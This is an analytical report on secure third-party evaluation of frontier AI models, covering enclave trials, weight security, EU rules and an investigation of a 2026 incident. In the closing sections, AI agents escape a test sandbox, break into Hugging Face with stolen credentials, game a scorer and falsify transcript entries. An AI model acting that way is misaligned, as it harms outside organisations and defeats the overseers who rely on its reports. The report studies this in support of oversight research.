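Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the code and returning the result took up 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The team didn't measure how much the enclave slowed the GPU, but cited an existing figure of less than 5 percent. An evaluator who wanted to change the code after seeing a result would need another round of approval, so reviews could take far more time than computing in a long investigation.

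The trial therefore tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. It provides little evidence of how well an enclave protects valuable files, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not protect either side's actual confidential assets.

### Tying a test result to one model

A published score is of little use to customers if they can't tell whether it belongs to the model they are using. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol to connect the two. It has three steps, of which the first is optional:

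1. The developer compresses the model inside an enclave. The enclave signs a statement that links the hash of the original weights to the hash of the compressed ones.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation of a fresh enclave that runs a public software image, then upload the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can tamper with the rest of the system. It releases one overall result and a signed statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. A public log stores the statement.
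3. A customer later uses the model in an enclave. Each answer comes with a signed statement that it was produced by the model with that result, which the customer can check against the log.

This protocol hides the weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer. A single overall result reveals very little about the weights. But the auditor can't read the individual answers, so a surprising score would be hard to investigate. TikTok's open-source framework ManaTEE also signs evaluation results together with a hash of the model.

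The prototype again used public material, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. AWS Nitro Enclaves could not use a GPU, so the researchers ran a version of Llama-3.1-8B compressed to four bits per weight on CPUs. It answered 51.4 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Some of that gap came from a difference in how much text the two set-ups could process at once. Still, the signed link in the first step proves only where the compressed model came from, not that it behaves like the original.

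| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, four processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 percent. It cost 2.2 times as much as running the model without an enclave because it needed a larger rented machine, part of which had to run the host system. Schnabl and colleagues also report a cost 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure matches the processor without an enclave. By their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

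Small tests would still be affordable. A thousand answers of 500 tokens each would take about three days and cost $29. The multiparty system PUMA would need years for the same job with a model of similar size. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

The prototype's users have to trust AWS, which both makes the enclave technology and runs the cloud. Repeating an audit on enclaves from several makers would let each reader of the results rely on whichever maker they trust. But every extra enclave would hold a copy of the weights and the questions, so a flaw in any one could leak both.

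### Google's double-blind evaluation

On August 27, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Outside organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, with questions that Google couldn't see.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) went first. It used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, that no model had ever processed. The prompts were meant to elicit help with weapons, cyberattacks, violent crime and other harms. Singapore's AI Safety Institute followed with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. PySyft again coordinated the approvals.

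According to OpenMined, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. The technical report by Trask and colleagues is less clear about what left the enclave. Its overview diagram mentions only aggregate metrics, but in its description of the experiment, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the outputs. So at least in AVERI's test, the evaluator received the responses themselves.

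This was a black-box test with secret questions. Nothing in the technical report suggests that the evaluators obtained log-probabilities, activations or gradients, or could fine-tune or steer the model. The test gave them better protection than Google's public service would have, but no deeper access to the model. The report doesn't include the model's scores, so it is unclear whether fresh, secret questions produced different results from familiar ones.

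In double-blind testing, an enclave protects the evaluator's questions only if the program inside it doesn't send them out, so the evaluator wants to read the program. But the developer's program contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out the sensitive parts. A tool then confirms that the hidden code calls only functions from an approved list. None of these functions, such as one that adds two tables of numbers, can send data anywhere. An evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

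Google's pilot didn't fully apply this. Gemini's software uses proprietary functions, and the team decided that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering. As a result, the enclave contained code that AVERI could neither inspect nor check against a list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

Trask and colleagues disclose two more gaps. Google publishes the source code and expected measurements of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But only Google can build an identical copy, because each build uses its private signing keys. The pilot also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation.

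Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud provider and the hardware maker have too little incentive to collude against the user, and the protection depends on that assumption. But in this trial, the cloud provider was also the company AVERI wanted to hide its questions from.

To read the prompts, someone at Google would still have had to plant code in a part of the program that AVERI couldn't inspect, tamper with the operating system, or defeat the hardware, perhaps with a physical attack like TEE.fail. An employee could not do any of these by accident. The pilot therefore protects well against test questions getting into training data through ordinary logs, but less well against a developer determined to cheat.

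The pilot was an easier test of protecting the weights because they stayed in Google's own cloud, so Google didn't have to trust another company's machines or technicians. A developer that rents its computers from another company would face a harder decision because it would need that trust.

The slowdown of less than 5 percent cited in the technical report is a 2023 figure from NVIDIA. Trask and colleagues didn't measure the slowdown in their pilot or report how much money or staff time the evaluation took. They identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. The pilot used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, and they say larger models will need clusters of protected machines, which they plan to try next.

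They also speculate that enclaves could make testing very capable models on hacking safer. They suggest that if a model altered its own weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. This would require repeated measurement during the test, in addition to the usual attestation at startup.

### Pour Demain's design for examining a model's internals

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, wants enclaves to let evaluators do more than ask a model questions and read its answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) had already examined how outsiders could safely run "deeper-than-black-box" evaluations remotely, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that white-box access might be suitable if privacy-preserving tools can support it. Pour Demain has since proposed an architecture, which McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its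 weights*. Their company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave platform that Pour Demain used to try it out.

In this design, the developer provides the weights and the software that runs them, and the auditor provides a dataset and evaluation code. The enclave runs a computation that both have approved. The auditor's code works through an interface with four functions, each of which raises its own concerns about leaks. This gives the auditor less freedom to use the model than the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues recommend.

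| Function | What an auditor could do with it | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | Apply a probe for deception | Recordings from many layers could help rebuild the model |
| Steering | Suppress signs that the model recognises a test, then see how it behaves | Text from a model whose safeguards may no longer work |
| Expert routing | See which of the model's "experts" process each token | Parts of the architecture |
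| Input gradients | Find the words in a prompt that most affect the answer | In simple models, the weights themselves |

These functions would cover most of the internal techniques that helped auditors in the experiments described earlier. They don't include fine-tuning, even though it did more than the internal tools to reveal hidden abilities in AISI's sandbagging game.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* sets out an architecture with the same main parts and calls it "de facto glass-box". The paper also gives the most candid assessment of the architecture's readiness. The underlying enclave technology is fit for production, but the instrumentation interface is a concrete design that someone still has to build and test.

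A controlled export pipeline sits between the interface and the outside world. It restricts and monitors what the auditor takes out, which reduces the risk of weight extraction but doesn't eliminate it. An engineer can easily program the pipeline to count bytes, but choosing a safe limit is much harder and will be partly guesswork until someone measures how much activations reveal about a large model's weights.

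One way to export less is to interpret the measurements inside the enclave. *Auditor in a box* discusses replacing a human intermediary with a trusted language model in a trusted environment. The model could read confidential evidence and release only its verdict. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reports experiments of this kind with an H100 and Intel TDX, in which a second model, from a different vendor, monitored the first and paraphrased text. Paraphrasing might destroy data that a malicious program had hidden in its choice of words. But an auditor who received only a verdict would have to trust the model that gave it, and that model could make mistakes or be misled by the evidence.

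The glass-box paper also describes three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently, in the hope that more developers will accept one. In any layout, much depends on who has physical access to the machines. A developer that hosts the enclave keeps its weights on its own site, but its technicians could attack the auditor's questions. If the auditor hosts it, the weights are more exposed. An independent host has less reason to attack either side, but both have to trust its staff. An enclave reduces the amount of trust these choices require, but the choice of host still matters.

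### The test on GLM-5.1

Pour Demain tried the approach on GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in April 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use it, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.1*. The model has about 744 billion parameters, far more than the Llama model in the Cambridge trial, and needed eight GPUs working together.

The evaluation software was vLLM-Lens, an interpretability tool from AISI. It extends vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. *vLLM-Lens* reports that the tool is 8 to 44 times faster than alternatives on a single GPU and can run across many machines. It supports probes and steering, but unless modified it is less flexible than some other tools. A restricted tool may be easier for a developer to approve, though it gives auditors less room to try new methods.

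McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential computing made this set-up 33 to 38 percent slower, compared with about 5 to 7 percent for ordinary inference. They attribute the difference to instruction traffic between the CPU and the GPU. A GPU carries out hundreds of small operations to produce one token, and the CPU normally sends it an instruction for each. vLLM avoids most of this traffic by recording the sequence of operations once, so that a single instruction per token makes the GPU replay it.

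vLLM-Lens copies activations with hooks, which are small pieces of Python code that run as the model reaches each layer. A replay happens entirely on the GPU and skips that code. The tool therefore turns the recording off and uses "eager mode", in which the CPU again sends every instruction separately. The GPU computes at nearly full speed under confidential computing, but the encrypted connection between CPU and GPU adds a small delay to each exchange. With a recording, there are few exchanges per token. In eager mode there are hundreds.

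Pour Demain separated the two effects by running vLLM in eager mode without the hooks. The times below appear to come from a second, unnamed model, because McCann-Sayles and Verma list different percentages for GLM-5.1.

| Configuration | Without confidential computing | With it | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on, no hooks | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
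| Eager mode, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Eager mode with vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Eager mode accounts for 33.1 of the 38.3 percent, so the hooks contribute only about 5 percentage points. Based on the table, the range of 33 to 38 percent appears to cover two models, with GLM-5.1 at the lower figure.

Each percentage compares a configuration inside the enclave with the same configuration outside it. Eager mode is about 3.6 times slower than ordinary inference even without an enclave, and the complete set-up takes nearly five times as long as ordinary inference on an unprotected machine. Auditors who used this tool on an unprotected machine would already face most of that delay, and the enclave would add roughly a third to their running time.

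Engineers could reduce the slowdown by using eager mode only for the layers under study and replaying the rest. McCann-Sayles and Verma leave this to future work and argue that the simple version is already fast enough. That seems fair for an audit lasting a few days. Tinfoil has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but its explanation is consistent with NVIDIA's description of the encrypted link between CPU and GPU.

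The test provides more evidence about speed than about security. The weights were public, so Pour Demain would have lost nothing if they had leaked. The published timings cover the hooks but not gradients or expert routing. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that Pour Demain also demonstrated its access controls, but they don't report how much data those controls let out or whether anyone tried to get around them. The test also used H200s, which belong to NVIDIA's Hopper generation and leave the links between the eight GPUs unencrypted. A developer with secret weights would have to guard those links or use newer chips.

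### The trial that is still missing

There seems to be no published trial in which an outside evaluator examined the internals of a leading closed model inside an enclave. Google's pilot used a closed model and Pour Demain's took internal measurements, but doing both in one trial would be harder than doing either alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place.

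Part of the difficulty is hiding the architecture. To record a layer's activations, an auditor has to specify the layer, and the length of each recorded vector reveals the model's width. Bucknall and colleagues list such details among the things developers want to hide, and McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that even the size of the weight file can be sensitive. To hide the architecture, the interface could give layers arbitrary labels and return only probe scores. Trask and colleagues instead plan to have the auditor describe a computation and the enclave fill in the details later. No one has published a test of either approach on a closed frontier model.

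The developer's software is another obstacle. Google couldn't open all of Gemini's code to inspection, even for a test that exchanged only text. An instrumented version would add code with direct access to the activations, and both sides would have to approve it.

None of the four trials reports an attempt to steal the weights through the evaluation code. Researchers could test this with an open-weight model, since a successful attack would harm nobody. Attackers could try to get as much as possible past the export controls through the interface, and researchers could then compare what they recovered with the real weights. The results could provide the first measured limit on how much an auditor can safely take out.

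## How well developers protect weights today and what access outsiders get

Developers currently give outside evaluators less access than the enclave trials show is possible. According to leaked ratings, OpenAI and Anthropic can't yet reliably keep a capable state from getting their weights. The best-documented cases of outside access involve text and documents rather than measurements of a model's internals. European law now calls for both security and access from large developers but doesn't define how much access is enough.

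### Security ratings for OpenAI and Anthropic

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five levels. The newspaper attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A company at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers.

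Many outlets repeated the story, but the repetition adds no evidence for it. *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Zougkalas, 2026) and *חשש בארה"ב* (ynet, 2026) both take the ratings from the *Financial Times*, and Reuters could not verify the report. Some versions are also harsher than the original. The subheading of *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3, while the article's text puts them "at or below" that level.

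A named expert does support the report. According to Mehta, Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, said the companies were "not even fully" at SL3.

Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low, because outside reviewers may miss weaknesses visible only from inside as well as defences that the company keeps secret. To settle the matter, Anthropic would have to let outside security experts examine its systems, so checking how well a company guards its weights also depends on access.

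A single rating doesn't show which security measures a company lacks. Under RAND's SL3, even authorised users couldn't read the weights directly, but a company could miss that level for some other reason. The leaked ratings therefore don't show whether engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic can read the weights.

Anthropic's statements support the broader finding. Faisal reports that in an August 2026 risk report, the company judged its security not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer meets the necessary standard, and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

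According to Mehta, Rosen wants companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access, all of which could slow model development. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require AI companies to do more.

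On December 2, two days before the ratings appeared, the US National Security Agency said that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, which could put even encrypted weights at risk. American authorities don't consider the threat immediate or widespread, according to ynet. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

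That advice suggests the main worry is public-key encryption, not the symmetric encryption that normally protects a large file. But in the enclave design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the key service uses public-key encryption to send the file's key to the enclave. Someone who had copied the encrypted weights and recorded that message might be able to decrypt the message years later, and then use the key to decrypt the weights. A developer that wants long-term secrecy therefore has to protect old messages as well as the current file.

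### What Anthropic's controls do about its own staff

Anthropic described its defences in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3, a stricter tier of its safety policy. It listed more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for states. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only programs on an approved list. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. It called these limits preliminary, and wrote in its longer report on ASL-3 that the first version of its protections would almost certainly be imperfect.

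Both controls make theft harder for a lone insider, but they aren't meant to keep the weights from everyone. The authorisation rule lets some people in, and two colleagues who cooperate can satisfy it. The limit on outgoing data slows down a thief who already has access, whether an employee or an intruder.

The policy in force soon afterwards also distinguished two kinds of insider. "Basic" insiders had no access, even temporary, to systems that process the weights, while "sophisticated" insiders had lasting access or could request temporary access. ASL-3 covered basic insiders but not sophisticated ones, so it was meant to protect the weights from most of the company's staff, but not from the few people who had the best opportunity to take them.

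A later, more ambitious version of the policy calls for protection against insider threats. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that it also recommends, citing RAND's SL4, that the whole industry guard against chief executives as possible insider threats. That recommendation comes close to saying that no single person should be able to take the weights. The August report shows that Anthropic did not yet meet this standard in practice.

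### Insiders who never touch the weight file

In October 2026, an alleged attempt to make secret recordings drew attention to insider threats at OpenAI. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers see the case as a reason for AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. The case is weak evidence about the safety of weights because the allegation concerns recording.

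A hidden microphone could pick up engineers discussing a training method, the model's architecture or the procedure for approving access to the weights, though it couldn't pick up a terabyte of weights. An enclave wouldn't protect against a bugged meeting room, but the draft SL5 standard's ban on microphones in its most secure rooms would help.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a confirmed case in which a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They then used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

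Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took any weights. Better protection of the weight file would not have stopped these contractors, because they only needed to be able to run the model. To stop them, a developer would have to check who holds each key, what the key allows and when it expires.

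AI agents may have to count as insiders too. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August report, lists an instance in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Rules written for people don't automatically cover software that does the same work, so a company has to set its agents' read access as carefully as its engineers'.

### What evaluators have received

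Outside testing of frontier models has become fairly common. Hurel and colleagues note that the UK's AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models before their release and has voluntary agreements with frontier developers. In 2025, the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including possible backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. It is hard to tell from the number of tests how deeply the testers could examine the models, but individual cases make this clearer.

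Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its 2025 pilot risk report because they might help someone misuse a model or because they were commercially sensitive. It gave the full text to METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out substantial tasks, and asked METR to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. METR could therefore judge the company's argument and check whether the company had hidden anything without good reason.

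Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access. It doesn't make the weights less secure, because METR could read the text without connecting to the model. The table adds three cases described earlier.

| Outside organisation | Subject | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report | Passages missing from the public version |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI's o3 | Written reasoning, which it could edit |
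| AISI | Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | A version with its safeguards switched off |
| AVERI | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Answers to questions that it kept secret from Google |

The access in these cases goes well beyond what an ordinary customer gets, but the only evidence they are known to have produced is answers, written reasoning and documents. This is consistent with Charnock and colleagues' statement in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

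Access also varies by company. Hurel and colleagues cite research that found that some major developers were transparent while others gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. This difference matters more when a company doesn't release its best model. Anthropic's August report mentions a "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended only for internal use. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. Outsiders can't buy access to such a model, so they can test it only if the company invites them.

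Outside review of the August report itself was also optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an external review but had not. thezvi, who welcomed the amount of detail in the report, thought the Trust should ask for one next time.

Security is only one reason evaluators get less than they want. A UK government paper from September 2025, which Hurel and colleagues summarise, says that evaluators struggle to get the information they need, and cites security and privacy risks, commercial secrecy and the lack of established practices for sharing information. A perfect enclave would help with the security risks and perhaps with some of the secrecy, but companies would still have to agree on what evaluators should receive.

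### A map of which access creates which risk

Hurel and colleagues set out to give developers and evaluators a common way to discuss these risks. The Royal United Services Institute's taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025 with engineers, evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and policy experts, including some from frontier developers. Thirty-nine experts contributed, and several reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project, although the published views are not necessarily Google's. Both Google and the evaluators who took part have an interest in how people rate the risks of access.

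The taskforce identified seven categories of risk:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or through distillation.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets around the safeguards without altering the model.
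- **Accidental exposure:** a person or system reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker uses an evaluator's stolen login details.
- **Access persistence:** access stays open after the agreed period, and an attacker exploits it.

Weaponisation, the use of a model to do serious harm, appears separately as a possible outcome.

Meta's LLaMA is the most relevant example for weights. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers unrestricted access to the model's files, and someone published the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. If the researchers had worked through an interface, they would have had no weight file to leak. The taskforce classes the case as accidental exposure.

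Attackers can also get in through a trusted partner. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen login tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts. The attackers used the tokens to take large amounts of customer data. No AI weights were involved, but an evaluator with a permanent login to a developer's systems would give attackers a similar way in.

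The taskforce then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, which would be significantly harder to carry out without it. "Medium" means the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. The full matrix covers eight kinds of access, and this table shows four.

| Risk | Asking questions | Reading internals | Changing internals | Training data |
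|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
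| Access persistence | Medium | Not rated | High | Not rated |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall. An attacker could remove safety training or insert a backdoor, and the changes would stay in the model for later users. The risk to later users assumes that the altered model goes back into use. If a developer gives the evaluator a separate copy and deletes it afterwards, the changes can't reach customers, though an unsafe copy could still do harm while it exists.

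The ratings for training data show that documents can carry serious risks too. A rival who knew a developer's data and training methods might build a similar model without the weights, so locking up the weights doesn't make outside-the-box access harmless.

### What the experts' ratings can establish

The matrix is too coarse for the dispute over weights because it puts reading activations and reading weights in the same row. That row has a high rating for theft because someone could copy the weights directly or steal architectural plans. An auditor who receives one probe score per answer falls in the same row as someone who holds the whole weight file, though the two pose very different risks.

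The row for changing internals has a similar problem because it covers both fine-tuning through a controlled service and editing the weights directly. If a developer cited the matrix to refuse access to activations or to a fine-tuning service, it would be relying on ratings that also reflect much more dangerous kinds of access. The taskforce distinguishes selected activations from full access to weights when it describes access levels, but not in its ratings.

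Expert workshops are a good way to find risks that one company or profession might overlook. A cybersecurity specialist will think of expired logins, while an interpretability researcher may know which measurements an audit needs. Workshops can also give evaluators and developers a shared vocabulary, which the two groups currently lack. But researchers need experiments, rather than workshops, to learn how often an attack would succeed or how many activations an attacker would need to reconstruct part of a frontier model.

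A "high" rating describes how important the access would be to an attack, not how likely anyone is to attempt one. Nobody can copy a weight file without some way to reach it, so the high rating for theft is close to true by definition.

Hurel and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the ratings "indicative rather than conclusive", explain that developers hold evidence outsiders can't see, and propose revising the ratings with data from real evaluations. Their work is also visibly unfinished, since they refer to six kinds of access in one place and seven in another, while the matrix has eight. They don't report how far individual experts disagreed, so it is hard to tell whether the ratings reflect a firm consensus or a compromise.

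The taskforce's recommendations are easier to apply than its ratings. To prevent theft, it suggests enclaves for access to weights, environments from which evaluators can't export data, session logs, and personnel screening. The export ban would still need an exception for the evaluator's results, since an audit is useless if its findings can't be shared. To prevent lingering access, the taskforce recommends credentials that expire automatically, regular checks, and a checklist for ending an evaluation. These measures might have shortened the contractors' weeks of access at Anthropic. The developer is responsible for the technical controls and shares most of the procedural and contractual duties with the evaluator. The taskforce advises matching protections to specific threats instead of restricting every kind of access.

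### European duties on security and access

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate dangerous capabilities and carry out adversarial tests. Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can sign, and it details how they can meet these duties.

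The Code asks signatories to protect their models against theft, including by insiders. Signatories also commit to giving independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as Hurel and colleagues report. Where appropriate, this includes access to internal components of the model and to versions without safety measures. The commitment could cover activations, which evaluators of closed models have rarely, if ever, received.

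The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through programming interfaces or other suitable technical means, including source code. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

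The duties to provide adequate security and sufficient access don't contradict each other as written. A developer could satisfy both by letting evaluators run approved tools inside a protected environment, since sufficient access doesn't have to include a copy of the weights. The Commission's powers fit this arrangement too, because its experts can get considerable access through programming interfaces and other technical means while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

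Words like "sufficient" and "appropriate" make the Code hard to apply. Hurel and colleagues point out that the Code does not define appropriate access in practice and that nobody has agreed on a minimum. Under the same sentence of the Code, a developer may consider answers and written reasoning sufficient, while an evaluator who suspects that a model recognizes tests without showing it in its output may consider activations essential.

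Companies also have much stronger incentives to interpret the security duty broadly. A developer would lose its investment if its weights were stolen, whereas a shallow evaluation does it little harm and may spare it an embarrassing finding. The Commission could correct this imbalance by stating which functions an evaluator should normally be able to use, such as fine-tuning, steering or probes on activations, and when security justifies withholding them. Without such guidance, Hurel and colleagues warn, jurisdictions may define adequate access differently, and evaluators who work across borders could face contradictory requirements.

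## What incident investigators need and what lockdown hides from them

Evaluators look for dangers a model might pose, whereas incident investigators have to explain something that has already happened. Investigators must establish which version of the model ran, what instructions and tools it had, what it did, what its reasoning and internal measurements show, and whether it would do the same thing again. OpenAI and Anthropic both faced these questions in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both investigations relied on large stores of transcripts, and Anthropic's also relied on running the models again. A developer could use transcripts and rerun models without letting anyone read the weights, but only if it had kept the right records and built the right tools beforehand.

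### How OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped from an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face detected the break-in first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, monitoring software that uses language models to sort security signals flagged the compromise. Staff then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. They could tell that an autonomous system was responsible, but not which model it used.

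On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own and that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. OpenAI's later technical report is less flattering. The alert that started the company's response came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff did not at first connect the two incidents. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. The companies established the link by comparing records, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its own investigation had turned up OpenAI's server name and the same storage account.

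OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced an alert to the same hacking test, but the people on call said there was no need to stop it. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the messages in early July. More logging alone would not have solved this problem, because OpenAI already had the evidence.

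### Reading the evidence with someone else's model

Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. Hugging Face later said the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (Fortune, 2026). It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house.

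METR had a similar problem when it studied the incident. It used GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst, but OpenAI's filters against hacking interfered until OpenAI provided access without them. Neither organisation gives a refusal rate, and the filters were doing roughly what their developers intended. Special access for vetted defenders can help, and OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to such a programme. But an investigator who relies on a closed model needs its developer's permission, and that developer may be the company under investigation. Hugging Face advises defenders to set up a capable model on their own hardware before an incident.

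### What METR could check

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based mainly on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had.

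| Question | What METR had | What METR lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Which models ran? | Transcripts showing about 95% of agents were an internal research model and 5% GPT-5.6 Sol | Certainty that no other model took part |
| With what instructions and tools? | Transcripts and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| What did the agents do? | Records of a little over 90% of their activity on the message board | Exact times for most actions, and activity lost in system resets |
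| Why did they do it? | The agents' written reasoning | The main model's activations |
| Would they do it again? | GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR could run | The main model, which OpenAI had locked away |

The written reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI said in July that the agents' goal was to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. An investigator with only a list of actions could easily have settled for OpenAI's simpler explanation.

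However, the transcripts were not fully reliable. METR estimates that agents falsified entries in over 7 percent of them, making commands appear to have produced results they hadn't. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means that no agent altered a log after the system had written it.

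Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that it might not have noticed if its AI analysts had lied. One of them described an agent's change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious or deceptive.

The seven questions OpenAI and METR had agreed on did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how far the security breach extended. The published explanation of the causes in training is therefore OpenAI's own. OpenAI blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also reviewed stored reasoning and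 found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits infrastructure during one of the training runs behind the main model. METR did not check this analysis.

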